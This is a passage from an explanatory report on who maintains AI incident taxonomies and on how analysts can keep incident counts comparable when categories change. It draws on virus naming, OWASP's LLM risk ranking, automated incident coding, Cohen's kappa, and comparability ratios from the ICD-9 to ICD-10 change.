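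The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV) decides both what groups of viruses are called and what belongs in them. Anyone can submit a proposal. Specialists review it, the executive committee votes, the wider membership ratifies the result, and the committee publishes a new official list about once a year. Writers can therefore show what a virus species included by citing a release number, without adding whose boundaries they followed. Virologists who disagree have no other official list to use, so they have to persuade the committee.

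Even ICTV's clear mandate has limits. On 11 February 2020, the day WHO named the disease COVID-19, an ICTV study group named the virus SARS-CoV-2. WHO avoided that name in public messages because it feared the word "SARS" would alarm people, so the names of the disease and the virus diverged in ordinary speech as well as in the literature. ICTV also classifies viruses only down to the species level and leaves strains and variants to others, which lets laboratories name a new variant in days.

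### Who decides in AI

The AI Incident Database decides which taxonomies it hosts, but contributors are responsible for what each one contains. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database's editors assume reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for new taxonomies. A taxonomy should not substantially duplicate another, should come from people with relevant expertise, and should favour no vendor. Its categories need unique identifiers and definitions clear enough to resolve disputes, and ideally they should map to other major schemes.

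The policy is sensible. Its editors prefer taxonomies that contributors have already applied to all the relevant incidents, though none of the hosted taxonomies currently meets that standard. People with an ongoing commitment to classify incidents may be given a say in decisions, which is a fair way to reward work but also favours organisations that can pay annotators. The policy gives no timetable and no way to contest a refusal.

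Until 2026, OWASP ordered its list for language models by practitioners' votes alone. For OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, the project's classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort, which is why both figures are in circulation. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

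The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports. In the final list, prompt injection is first and misinformation is seventh.

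The weights given to the vote and the data can change the ranking. Suppose, hypothetically, that OWASP averaged the two ranks, and that prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the data, while misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the data. Misinformation would then rank above prompt injection, with an average of 5.5 against 6, whereas the vote alone would put prompt injection higher.

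| | Vote rank | Data rank | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 5.5 |

The lower score ranks higher, so equal weights would reverse the order.

The project leaders say they give data the smaller weight because one noisy year could otherwise override practitioners' judgement. They also argue that few clean attacks reach a public database because teams fight prompt injection hard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That may be right, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less damage than practitioners believe, and the same argument could be used to explain away almost any disagreement between the vote and the data. Records of attempted attacks, including those that defences stopped, would help to distinguish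 these explanations.

Capture is possible here too. OWASP announced four new industry sponsors alongside the list, and the list's founder is an executive at a security company. Firms that sell protection against a risk benefit when that risk ranks high. There is no sign that sponsors changed the 2026 order, and a vote by hundreds of people is hard to steer. Using outside incident data makes the ranking even harder to steer, which is a good reason to publish the data and give it more weight in later editions.

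The OECD wrote its common reporting framework as a global benchmark, but it cannot make anyone use it. Its authority comes from others adopting its wording. After it revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, for example, EU legislators put a very similar definition into the AI Act.

NIST mostly brings people together and then writes guidance. Its workshop on 14 May 2026 had speakers from the AI Incident Database, MIT and MITRE, and NIST says one aim was to explore definitions and taxonomy. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as prompt injection or model theft. The second covers harm caused by the use or malfunction of an AI system, which includes both a criminal's use of a model and a hallucination.

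The false visa applications of 2026 fit neither of Raunak and Cihon's categories well, since nobody attacked the model and the applications did no evident harm. By October, only five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA had published their definition of a control incident, which fits the case closely. However, the definition covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it includes an agent acting on its own but excludes criminal misuse, although Raunak and Cihon's second category contains both.

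More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its report, IR 8621, in November. NIST's summary of the work ahead includes an update to its general guide on responding to cybersecurity incidents, better collection of evidence, and clearer responsibilities for developers and users. It does not mention a common taxonomy, so people probably can't count on NIST to supply one soon.

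| Scheme | Who can propose | Who decides | How to contest a decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | Anyone | WHO, with its committees | Submit a new proposal | Weeks in an emergency; otherwise a year or more |
| CWE | Anyone | MITRE staff | Argue in the public tracker | Next version at the earliest, three or four a year |
| Plant names | Anyone, in a journal | Committees, then a congress | Vote at the congress | Two years or more |
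| Viruses | Anyone | ICTV's committee and members | Submit a new proposal | About a year |
| OWASP list for language models | Contributors to the project | Vote and incident data | Wait for the next edition | One to two years |
| AI Incident Database | Makers of taxonomies | The database's editors | Write to the editors | No published limit |

### One authority or several

A single maintainer makes totals comparable, because everyone counts under the same definitions and adopts changes on the same day. Companies would also be more certain of their duties, since a developer that operates in California, New York and the EU now has to test each event against at least two legal definitions. A single maintainer can also write the links from a retired category to its replacements, which outsiders would otherwise have to reconstruct.

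One argument for having several maintainers is that their schemes answer different questions, such as how an attacker got in or who was harmed. Another is that competition limits the damage one sponsor or government can do, a risk CVE's users faced in 2025 when the program's US government funding nearly lapsed.

The cases here don't support the common claim that several bodies can update a taxonomy faster than one. WHO produced a COVID-19 code within three weeks, and MITRE updates ATLAS monthly on its own. AviList took about four years, largely because the maintainers of several lists had to agree. How quickly a category is added seems to depend more on preparation and staff than on the number of maintainers.

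Sidhu and colleagues attribute friction to competing definitions rather than competing taxonomies, because definitions determine legal duties. That distinction is hard to maintain under the EU's AI Act, because Article 73 gives providers less time to report some kinds of harm than others. The deadline therefore depends on an event's category, and two authorities that categorized the same event differently would create the same friction.

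The bird lists are a different kind of counterexample. They imposed no duties by themselves, but they all listed which species exist, and the differences between them caused years of extra work. By contrast, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define incidents differently without much trouble, because neither can fine a company for failing to report. Problems arise only when people add the two totals together.

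So the claim holds in many cases, but for a different reason from the one Sidhu and colleagues give. Competing definitions or taxonomies cause friction when they answer the same question for the same people, most of all when money or legal duties depend on the answer. By that standard, CSET's taxonomy of harms and GMF's taxonomy of technical failures can coexist indefinitely, while the maintainers of the overlapping risk lists (MIT's domains, IBM's atlas and AIR 2024) would help users by merging them or at least agreeing on a common top level.

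### A small core with free extensions

As a middle course, one body could maintain a short core list that everyone uses and let others add detail below it. ICTV does something similar by ruling on species but not on variants. For AI incidents, the core might be the OECD's five grades of severity, perhaps ten kinds of harm, and a field for whether somebody attacked or instructed the system. CSET, MIT and others could keep their own categories, as long as each one fell under a single core category.

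The ICD's history shows how hard it is to enforce a shared core. WHO had one, but national versions still altered categories they were only supposed to subdivide, usually to suit billing. AI taxonomies don't face that pressure from billing, but a legislature that wants an unusual category will write it into law whatever the core contains. A very short core would at least give governments fewer categories to change.

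The core's ten kinds of harm would serve to add up totals. They are too coarse to teach anyone much on their own, as some experts would object, and people who investigate causes would go on using GMF or ATLAS. Finding a maintainer is a more serious difficulty. The OECD has the standing among governments, but maintaining a live list takes permanent staff to answer proposals, and most of its work on incidents so far has been on definitions, a reporting form and a monitor of news reports. NIST has staff and technical depth, but foreign governments may hesitate to depend on one country's agency, particularly after it renamed the whole subject within a few months.

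A joint committee might be more acceptable. AviList's example suggests that maintainers will give up some independence if they get seats on the body that replaces their lists. The committee would need money from more than one government and an open licence, so that others could continue the work if the funding stopped. Like WHO, it could reserve codes for emergencies and make changes that break trends on fixed dates, though more often than every five years. It should also publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal, as WHO does, and answer the objection the submitter actually made.

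The AI Incident Database's editors could, without waiting for a committee, require any new taxonomy they host to include a mapping to the OECD's kinds of harm. The database's policy already treats mapping to other major taxonomies as an ideal. OWASP has shown that a volunteer project can produce such mappings. Invicti reports that an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links all ten risks to nine other frameworks and cites the version of each.

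## Reclassifying old incident reports

When a crosswalk can't convert the old codes, as after a split, an analyst who still has the original reports can use them to reclassify the incidents. This takes much longer than converting codes, but it works after any change of categories, even a move to an unrelated scheme.

### What to keep

Recoding requires the full text of each report, its source and its dates. A coder can assign new codes without the earlier ones, but an analyst needs both sets to see which records changed category.

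In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to preserve each report as evidence. Editors save the complete text with its web address, author, publication date and download date. They may remove menus and advertisements but not paraphrase. They also write a summary of each incident, usually about 500 characters, but it leaves out too much detail to be a good basis for reclassifying the incident.

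Copyright can also prevent recoding. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 264,776 news reports about AI incidents. About two thirds come from a licensed Chinese news archive, and for licensed sources the team releases only its labels and metadata. Anyone who wants to apply another scheme to those articles has to get them from the publisher.

Even the full text of an old report may not contain a fact that the new scheme needs. For example, the federal definition of a control incident depends on whether anybody instructed the agent, which a journalist writing in 2023 had no reason to ask. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, but 112 of them (8.4%) could not be assigned a category of harm to the individual child because the reports lacked detail. Coders should mark such cases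 "unknown", since a guess would later look like a finding.

Fields that editors add later can create false trends. The AI Incident Database has a field for the systems involved in an incident, but Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to research it when they open an older record for another reason. A chart of system tags by year could therefore rise because newer records have better tagging.

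### Coding by hand

Coders first need an annotation guide, or codebook, that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. They try it on a sample of reports and revise it. Two people then code the reports without seeing each other's answers. They settle disagreements by discussion or leave them to a third person, a step called adjudication.

One incident that Jiao and colleagues coded shows why definitions alone are not enough. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A coder could call this a physical harm or a loss of liberty. Jiao and colleagues chose loss of liberty because the student was not injured. Another team could choose physical harm, which would change its totals for both categories.

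Press reports rarely explain why a system failed, so annotators who use the GMF scheme often have to infer the cause. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators first record the system's goal, then judge the technology and the fault using earlier incidents with the same goal and their own expertise. In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Press coverage mentioned Facebook's neural networks, but an annotator would have to infer a fault such as too little training data.

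Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it fairly likely. They also link each label to the passages that support it and explain their reasoning, which helps the next coder if a definition changes. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential", so an analyst who dropped them would lose about half the labels. It is better to publish the two counts separately.

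### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most reports belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as in the actual coding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

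Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each one involves a loss of privacy.

| | Coder B: privacy | Coder B: not privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: privacy | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Coder A: not privacy | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 45 = 80 reports, so Pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "privacy" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of cases and "not privacy" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

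Correcting for chance agreement matters for rare categories because two coders who rarely use a label will agree on nearly every report by chance. If each coder finds three cases of loss of control in 100 reports, but only one case is on both lists, they agree on 96 reports, yet kappa is only 0.31.

For ordered grades, such as severity, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 1 and 4 more than one between 2 and 3. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also corrects for chance agreement.

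### How well people agree

Published figures for agreement between people classifying incidents vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for engineers who used a rulebook to sort failures in services that run AI models into four root causes. That is much easier than judging social harm from a newspaper. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports 0.31 for two expert reviewers who rated the severity of harm. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had two people label how companies, courts and others responded to incidents.

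| Study | What people coded | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 4 root causes | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 32 types of response | 300 records | κ = 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Risk level, cause and domain | 2,285 incidents | κ = 0.74 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | How the system failed | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
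| MIT | EU AI Act risk level | 10 incidents | Weighted κ = 0.56 |
| MIT | Severity of 10 types of harm | 10 incidents | Weighted κ = 0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues' figure may overstate agreement, because a language model suggested labels before the experts reviewed them, and two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree. Averages also hide categories with low agreement, such as controls against conflicts of interest, where Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.17. Jiao and colleagues follow a common convention that an alpha below 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. By that standard, most of the incident coding in the table is too inconsistent to prove a small change in a trend.

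### Why few schemes cover the whole database

In the first half of 2026, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Pittaras and McGregor estimated that an annotator needs three to five minutes per incident if the right labels already exist, and 20 to 30 minutes if new ones are needed. At those rates, one person would need 73 to 730 hours to cover the database, and adding a second coder would double the total. The work starts again whenever the classification scheme changes, and new incidents keep adding to it.

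Those who contribute taxonomies to the AI Incident Database have to reclassify old reports themselves. Few have the staff to keep doing this, which is probably why no taxonomy covers every incident. The obvious solution is to use software to classify the rest.

### MIT's incident tracker

MIT's tracker originally worked in three steps, according to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*:

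1. The program sends a model all the raw reports on an incident. The model summarises them, lists the harms and assigns categories from MIT's causal and domain taxonomies.
2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings.
3. The program stores the labels with a short justification for each, so that a person can trace a mistake.

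The tracker, run by the company Arcola AI, now rates its 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. In early spot-checks, the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

MIT's pilot study in June 2026 was more systematic but very small. Two reviewers independently coded 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the models, and then agreed on a final answer for each. MIT compared eight models with those answers, and four did worse than chance on EU AI Act risk levels. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all the clarifications added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the final answers on all five taxonomies at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

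This result is encouraging but limited. MIT tested the new prompt on the same 10 incidents that had guided the changes, and each incident moves a score by 10 percentage points. For severity, the human benchmark was only 0.31, so a model could match it and still be unreliable. The pilot covered only 10 of the 13 types of harm. MIT plans a larger study with a separate set of test incidents.

### The OECD monitor

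The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds its own incidents in the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
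3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as type of harm and severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The program finds the 10 most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

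The OECD publishes no accuracy figures for these steps. The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event, so a lawsuit reported a month later will probably appear as a new incident. The AI Incident Database would add that article to the existing record. Mengesha and colleagues, who counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, think the four-day limit materially affects its totals.

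### RiskNet

Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications built RiskNet from 683 million records, mostly news articles. They searched the records for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out reports of specific events. To qualify, a report had to name an actor, a type of incident and an AI system, and give a time or place.

The team then grouped reports of the same event. For each report, the program retrieved up to 300 similar ones, 150 by full text and 150 by extracted details, and a trained classifier predicted whether each pair described the same event. A report joined a group only if it matched every report already in it. When the team allowed looser chains, in which A matches B and B matches C, one group grew to more than 260,000 reports. The stricter rule produced 54,386 incidents, and a model trained on the 2,285 human-reviewed ones classified them all.

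Zhang and colleagues tested each stage separately.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying reports of AI risk | 95.5% of those selected were correct; 97.2% of the true ones found |
| Picking out specific events | 90.2% of those selected were correct; 76.2% of the true ones found |
| Grouping reports | 476 groups for 351 real incidents |
| Before or after deployment | 93.6% accurate |
| Intentional or not | 78.3% accurate |
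| EU AI Act risk level | 54.0% accurate |

On that test, counting groups would overstate the number of incidents by 36%. The risk levels are too unreliable to chart. Across MIT's subdomains, the model scored 0.58 when every label had equal weight and 0.37 when every subdomain did, so it did worse on the rarer subdomains.

### How automated coding distorts a trend

Changing the model or the prompt can change the totals even if the incidents stay the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents involve fraud. The old model finds 40 of them and wrongly adds 30 others, for a total of 70. It still classifies 96% of the incidents correctly. A better model finds 45 and wrongly adds 5, for a total of 50. If the analyst switched models in January, the chart would show fraud falling by more than a quarter.

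Changing the prompt can have a large effect. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a revised prompt raised the kappa between the model and two researchers' agreed answers from 0.76 to 0.97, although both tests used the same 100 incidents. The model can also change without anyone editing the program. Mylius's original tool used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so different models could have coded records made months apart. Even the same model may give different answers when run again. Over three runs in MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave consistent labels 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

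When Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract companies' responses from news articles, 86.7% of the extracted statements were faithful to the source, and most of the errors were in non-English articles. A comparison between countries based on such data would therefore partly reflect differences in the model's accuracy across languages.

Recoding old reports cannot add incidents that the press ignored. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then a database has to pick up the report. A chatbot's shocking answer in the United States is likely to pass all these filters, but harm from a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. The OECD notes that AI incidents are getting more media attention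 but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the direction of the trend depends on whether one measures total coverage or that share.

### Test sets, version records and full reruns

Maintainers can limit most of these problems, though not the gaps in press coverage. They need a fixed set of incidents that people have coded independently, and they must never use it to improve prompts. The set should include incidents from every category and from several languages, because a random sample would contain few rare cases. Popchanovska and colleagues chose their 300 records by category. Maintainers can then test each new model on the set and publish the errors for each category. If the scheme changes, people have to code the set again.

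Each label should be recorded with the exact model version and prompt, as well as the release and date that any code needs. Companies withdraw old models, so the answers and justifications are worth saving too. RiskNet's classifier is based on an open-weight model, which its owners can keep and rerun indefinitely.

When the model or prompt changes, the maintainer should reclassify the whole archive and keep the old labels. The new series will then have no break at the date of the change, and statisticians can calculate comparability ratios from the records coded both ways. The OECD is already reclassifying its incidents from before November 2024, which it first classified with older machine-learning methods. MIT plans to reclassify the full AI Incident Database with its new model and prompts.

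A rerun should use a saved copy of the archive, because editors keep adding reports to old incidents. A 2024 incident may get a new label because the new model classifies the same articles differently, or because an editor has since added a court filing. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of any export they use. With a saved copy, an analyst can run the old and new models on identical text and see how much of the change comes from the model.

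## Totals and trends across a change of categories

Once a maintainer has old and new labels for the same reports, it can work out how much of a change in its totals comes from the new categories. Health statisticians have made such comparisons for decades, mainly with a simple ratio.

### The comparability ratio

The comparability ratio of a category is its count under the new scheme divided by its count under the old one, on the same set of reports:

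C = new count / old count = (S + A) / (S + L)

S is the number of reports that stay in the category, A the number that arrive from other categories, and L the number that leave.

In an invented example, coders classify 1,000 reports in a database under both the old and new schemes. The old scheme puts 300 of them under "misuse". The new scheme keeps 180 of these in the category, removes 120 and adds 60 others, so the category now holds 240 reports. The ratio of the new count to the old is 240 / 300 = 0.80.

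The database has published 500 misuse incidents for 2025, under the old scheme, and 600 for 2026, under the new one. The new scheme would have put only about 500 × 0.80 = 400 incidents under misuse in 2025, so on a constant definition the rise is about 50%, compared with 20% when calculated from the published totals.

The ratio comes from a sample, so it has a sampling error. For a random sample of reports, the usual approximation is:

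SE(C) ≈ √[S(1 − C)² + L·C² + A] / (S + L)

The standard error here is √(7.2 + 76.8 + 60) / 300 = 12 / 300 = 0.04. A 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.88, so the rise could be anywhere from 37% to 66%. If the database had double-coded only 100 reports, with 30 under misuse and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.13. The interval would then include 1, and it would be unclear whether the category had shrunk at all.

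Disagreement between coders adds to these flows. At the levels of agreement usual for AI incidents, some reports would change category even if the same people applied the same scheme twice. A maintainer can measure this effect by having its coders apply the old scheme again to part of the sample and counting the reports that change category.

### The flows behind the ratio

The ratio shows only the net effect. The full table for the invented sample shows where the reports went.

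| Old category | New: misuse | New: malfunction | New: other | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 180 | 100 | 20 | 300 |
| Malfunction | 50 | 430 | 20 | 500 |
| Other | 10 | 40 | 150 | 200 |
| New total | 240 | 570 | 190 | 1,000 |

According to the table, 60% of old misuse reports stay, and 10% of malfunctions and 5% of "other" reports join them. An analyst can apply these three rates to any year's old counts:

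new misuse = 0.60 × old misuse + 0.10 × old malfunction + 0.05 × old other

The ratio of 0.80 gives the same answer as the full table only for a year with the same mix of incidents as the sample. Suppose 2025 had 500 misuse incidents, 1,500 malfunctions and 400 others, a much larger share of malfunctions than in the sample. The new scheme would then have counted 300 + 150 + 20 = 470 misuse incidents, and the rise to 600 would be 28%, not 50%. A maintainer should therefore publish the whole table, not just the ratios.

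The rates can drift too. If misuse in 2025 was mostly fraud and the double-coded sample was mostly hacking, 60% may be the wrong share to keep. Taking the sample from the months around the changeover limits this risk. If a scheme allows several labels per incident, the rows no longer add up to the number of reports, but the maintainer can still count S, L and A separately for each category.

### Deaths under ICD-9 and ICD-10

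The United States began coding deaths under ICD-10 in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, 2001) used ICD-10 to recode death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes. They covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, mostly those that their software could code automatically.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Ratio | Standard error |
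|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 71,804 | 49,954 | 0.6957 | 0.0018 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 0.0071 |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | 0.0042 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 | 0.0022 |
| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.6364 | 0.1184 |

The number of deaths attributed to pneumonia fell by almost a third because the coding rules changed between ICD-9 and ICD-10. When a death certificate lists several conditions, coders must pick one as the underlying cause. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so coders now more often choose the heart disease or stroke that came before it. An AI scheme that allows only one label per incident has the same weakness. If its maintainer changed the rule for choosing between "privacy" and "security", both totals would change even though the definitions had stayed the same.

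Unadjusted US deaths from influenza and pneumonia together fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio for the two diseases, 0.6982, gives 64,144 and reduces the drop to 0.7%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change in classification.

Deaths can move in and out of a category even when its ratio is 1. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both revisions, but its standard error was 0.0022, and it would have been zero if the same deaths had stayed in the category. By the formula above, that error implies that about 220 deaths left and about 220 others arrived. For syphilis, the only whole numbers that fit the printed error are 15 deaths that stayed, 18 that left and 6 that arrived.

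A ratio can go out of date, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. Under ICD-9, only definite diagnoses were classified as Alzheimer's, and vaguer terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" went into a category called presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths in the old Alzheimer's category rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, while those in presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Anderson and colleagues therefore put the ratio for 1998 at 1.69 or more, and thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Someone who used 1.55 for 1998 would estimate about 35,300 deaths instead of the 38,400 or so in the two categories combined, and would mistake the difference of 3,100 for new deaths in 1999.

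The ratio also depends on the exact coding rules. The first ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527, because ICD-10 coders could no longer assume that a crash on a road involved a motor vehicle. US officials then allowed that assumption, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Subgroups can also need their own ratios. CDC warns against applying the national ratios to a single age group, race or sex, since the mix of causes may differ. Applying a ratio calculated from English-language AI incident reports to Chinese ones would be a similar mistake.

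Anderson and colleagues generally withheld a ratio if either count was below 20, or if their sample included less than half of the deaths from that cause. AI databases would quickly run into the first limit. A sample of 1,000 reports across MIT's 24 subdomains averages about 42 per subdomain, so many of the rarer ones would have fewer than 20. A maintainer can double-code extra reports from rare categories, provided those reports get less weight when the maintainer counts reports moving into other categories.

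### Hospital stays for opioids

When US hospitals changed from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, analysts following the opioid epidemic had to use records that hospitals had coded in only one of the two systems. Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017) looked for a jump in the quarterly number of opioid-related stays in 14 states.

| Diagnosis in the hospital record | Change from third to fourth quarter of 2015 |
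|---|---|
| Any opioid diagnosis | +14.1% |
| Adverse effects of opioids taken as treatment | +63.2% |
| Dependence | +5.6% |
| Poisoning | −12.4% |
| Abuse | −21.1% |

Stays with any opioid diagnosis grew by 5.0% a quarter before the change and 3.5% a quarter after it. In the quarter of the change they rose by 7,514, from 53,422 to 60,936. Growth of 5% would have added about 2,700, so the new codes probably account for roughly 4,800 of the increase. This estimate is weaker than one from double coding, because it assumes that the epidemic didn't speed up in that quarter.

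Much of the jump came from the 14 ICD-10-CM codes for "opioid use, unspecified", which have no equivalent in the older system. These codes appeared in the records of 4,041 stays. Heslin and colleagues suggest that coders used them for patients the older system had missed, whose records lacked the detail for a more exact diagnosis. The higher figure may therefore be more accurate, but it still can't be compared with earlier figures.

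A break like this can mislead people who evaluate policy. Forty states had laws protecting people who call for help when someone overdoses. An analyst who didn't know about the new codes might credit such a law with the 12.4% fall in poisonings. *How Opioid-Related Codes Translate From ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM* (2017), from AHRQ, the US agency for health care research, presents the opioid case as an illustration for researchers who study other conditions.

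### The CWE Top 25

MITRE's yearly Top 25 ranks software weaknesses by how often they cause publicly recorded vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. Before 2025, MITRE counted weaknesses using a simplified set of 130 codes. It replaced any code outside the set with its nearest ancestor in the set, or dropped the code if it had no ancestor there. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition counts the original codes without converting them.

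Broad weaknesses lost the records they used to inherit. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) lists 219 records for CWE-269, improper privilege management, without the conversion and 633 with it, a comparability ratio of about 0.35. The news site SecurityWeek reported that the weakness fell off the list along with five others, including improper authentication and the use of hard-coded credentials. All six ranked between 26th and 40th, according to MITRE's companion list (2025). Three kinds of buffer overflow were among the new entries. These changes do not show that programmers had become better at managing privileges or worse at managing memory.

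In the same edition, MITRE also selected 9,468 records, 24% of the total, as candidates for new codes and used a language model to suggest some of the codes. One large source of records often listed both a specific weakness and its parent, so MITRE deleted the parents. The share of records that came with a code from their own publisher rose from 53% to 67%. Each of these changes could move a weakness's rank, and the two counts for CWE-269 measure only the end of the conversion.

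MITRE did check one trend under both the old and new rules. The share of codes in the Top 25 that it discourages coders from using fell from 10.19% to 5.42%, which it reads as a sign of better coding. Because the end of the conversion could have caused the fall by itself, MITRE also applied the old rule to the 2025 data, and the share still fell. It could do the same for the whole ranking and publish each weakness's place under both rules.

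The 2024 edition also had a break in comparability. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) reports that a new method changed many ranks and that only three weaknesses kept their place. Cross-site scripting's move to first place in that edition may therefore be partly due to the new method. Another break may follow with CWE 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced for 28 October 2026 with a substantially changed data model. A new data model doesn't necessarily change any counts, but a changed hierarchy would.

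### Species counts

Biologists disagree about what a species is. Under a phylogenetic concept, roughly, any group of populations with its own distinct line of descent counts as a species, even if it could interbreed with its neighbours. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compared published classifications of the same organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under another one. The phylogenetic classifications had 48% more species.

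This is also double coding, with a ratio of 1.48, but the sample is not random. Biologists may prefer to re-examine groups they expect to split, so the ratio for all organisms could be lower.

Splitting a species also leaves each new one with fewer animals and a smaller range. Conservation lists use population and range to decide which species are endangered, so the number of endangered species can rise even when the animals themselves haven't changed. Agapow (2005), in *Species*, points out that the regions picked for their many unique species could change too. Splitting can also change severity grades for AI incidents. If a database splits one large incident into 50 small ones, the number of incidents rises and their average severity falls.

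### Bounds without double coding

Often no incidents have been coded under both the old and new categories, and the old reports are unavailable. If each incident has only one category, a crosswalk that shows whether each old category falls wholly or partly within each new one still gives limits for each total. The lower limit for a new category is the number of old records in categories that fall wholly within it. The upper limit also includes the records in every old category that falls partly within it.

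Suppose an old scheme had 200 incidents under "scams" and 200 under "deepfakes" in 2025. The new scheme has a category "fraud", which contains all scams and some deepfakes. The 2025 figure for fraud is therefore between 200 and 400. If the 2026 count is 450, fraud has risen by between 12.5% and 125%. If it is 300, fraud could have risen or fallen.

Reading a small sample of the reports narrows the limits considerably. If an analyst reads 50 of the 200 deepfake reports, chosen at random, and finds that 20 describe fraud, the 2025 figure is about 280, with a 95% interval of roughly 250 to 310. The rise to 450 is then between 45% and 80%.

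### The finest grouping both schemes can count

An analyst can also merge categories until the old and new schemes agree on the boundaries. The procedure has three steps.

1. List every old category and every new category.
2. Draw a line between an old and a new category whenever they share any events, which means for every relation except "disjoint".
3. Put all categories that the lines connect, directly or through others, into one group.

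Each group then has the same total under both schemes, because no event can move from one group to another. Any finer grouping would separate categories joined by a line, so some events could change groups and the totals might differ.

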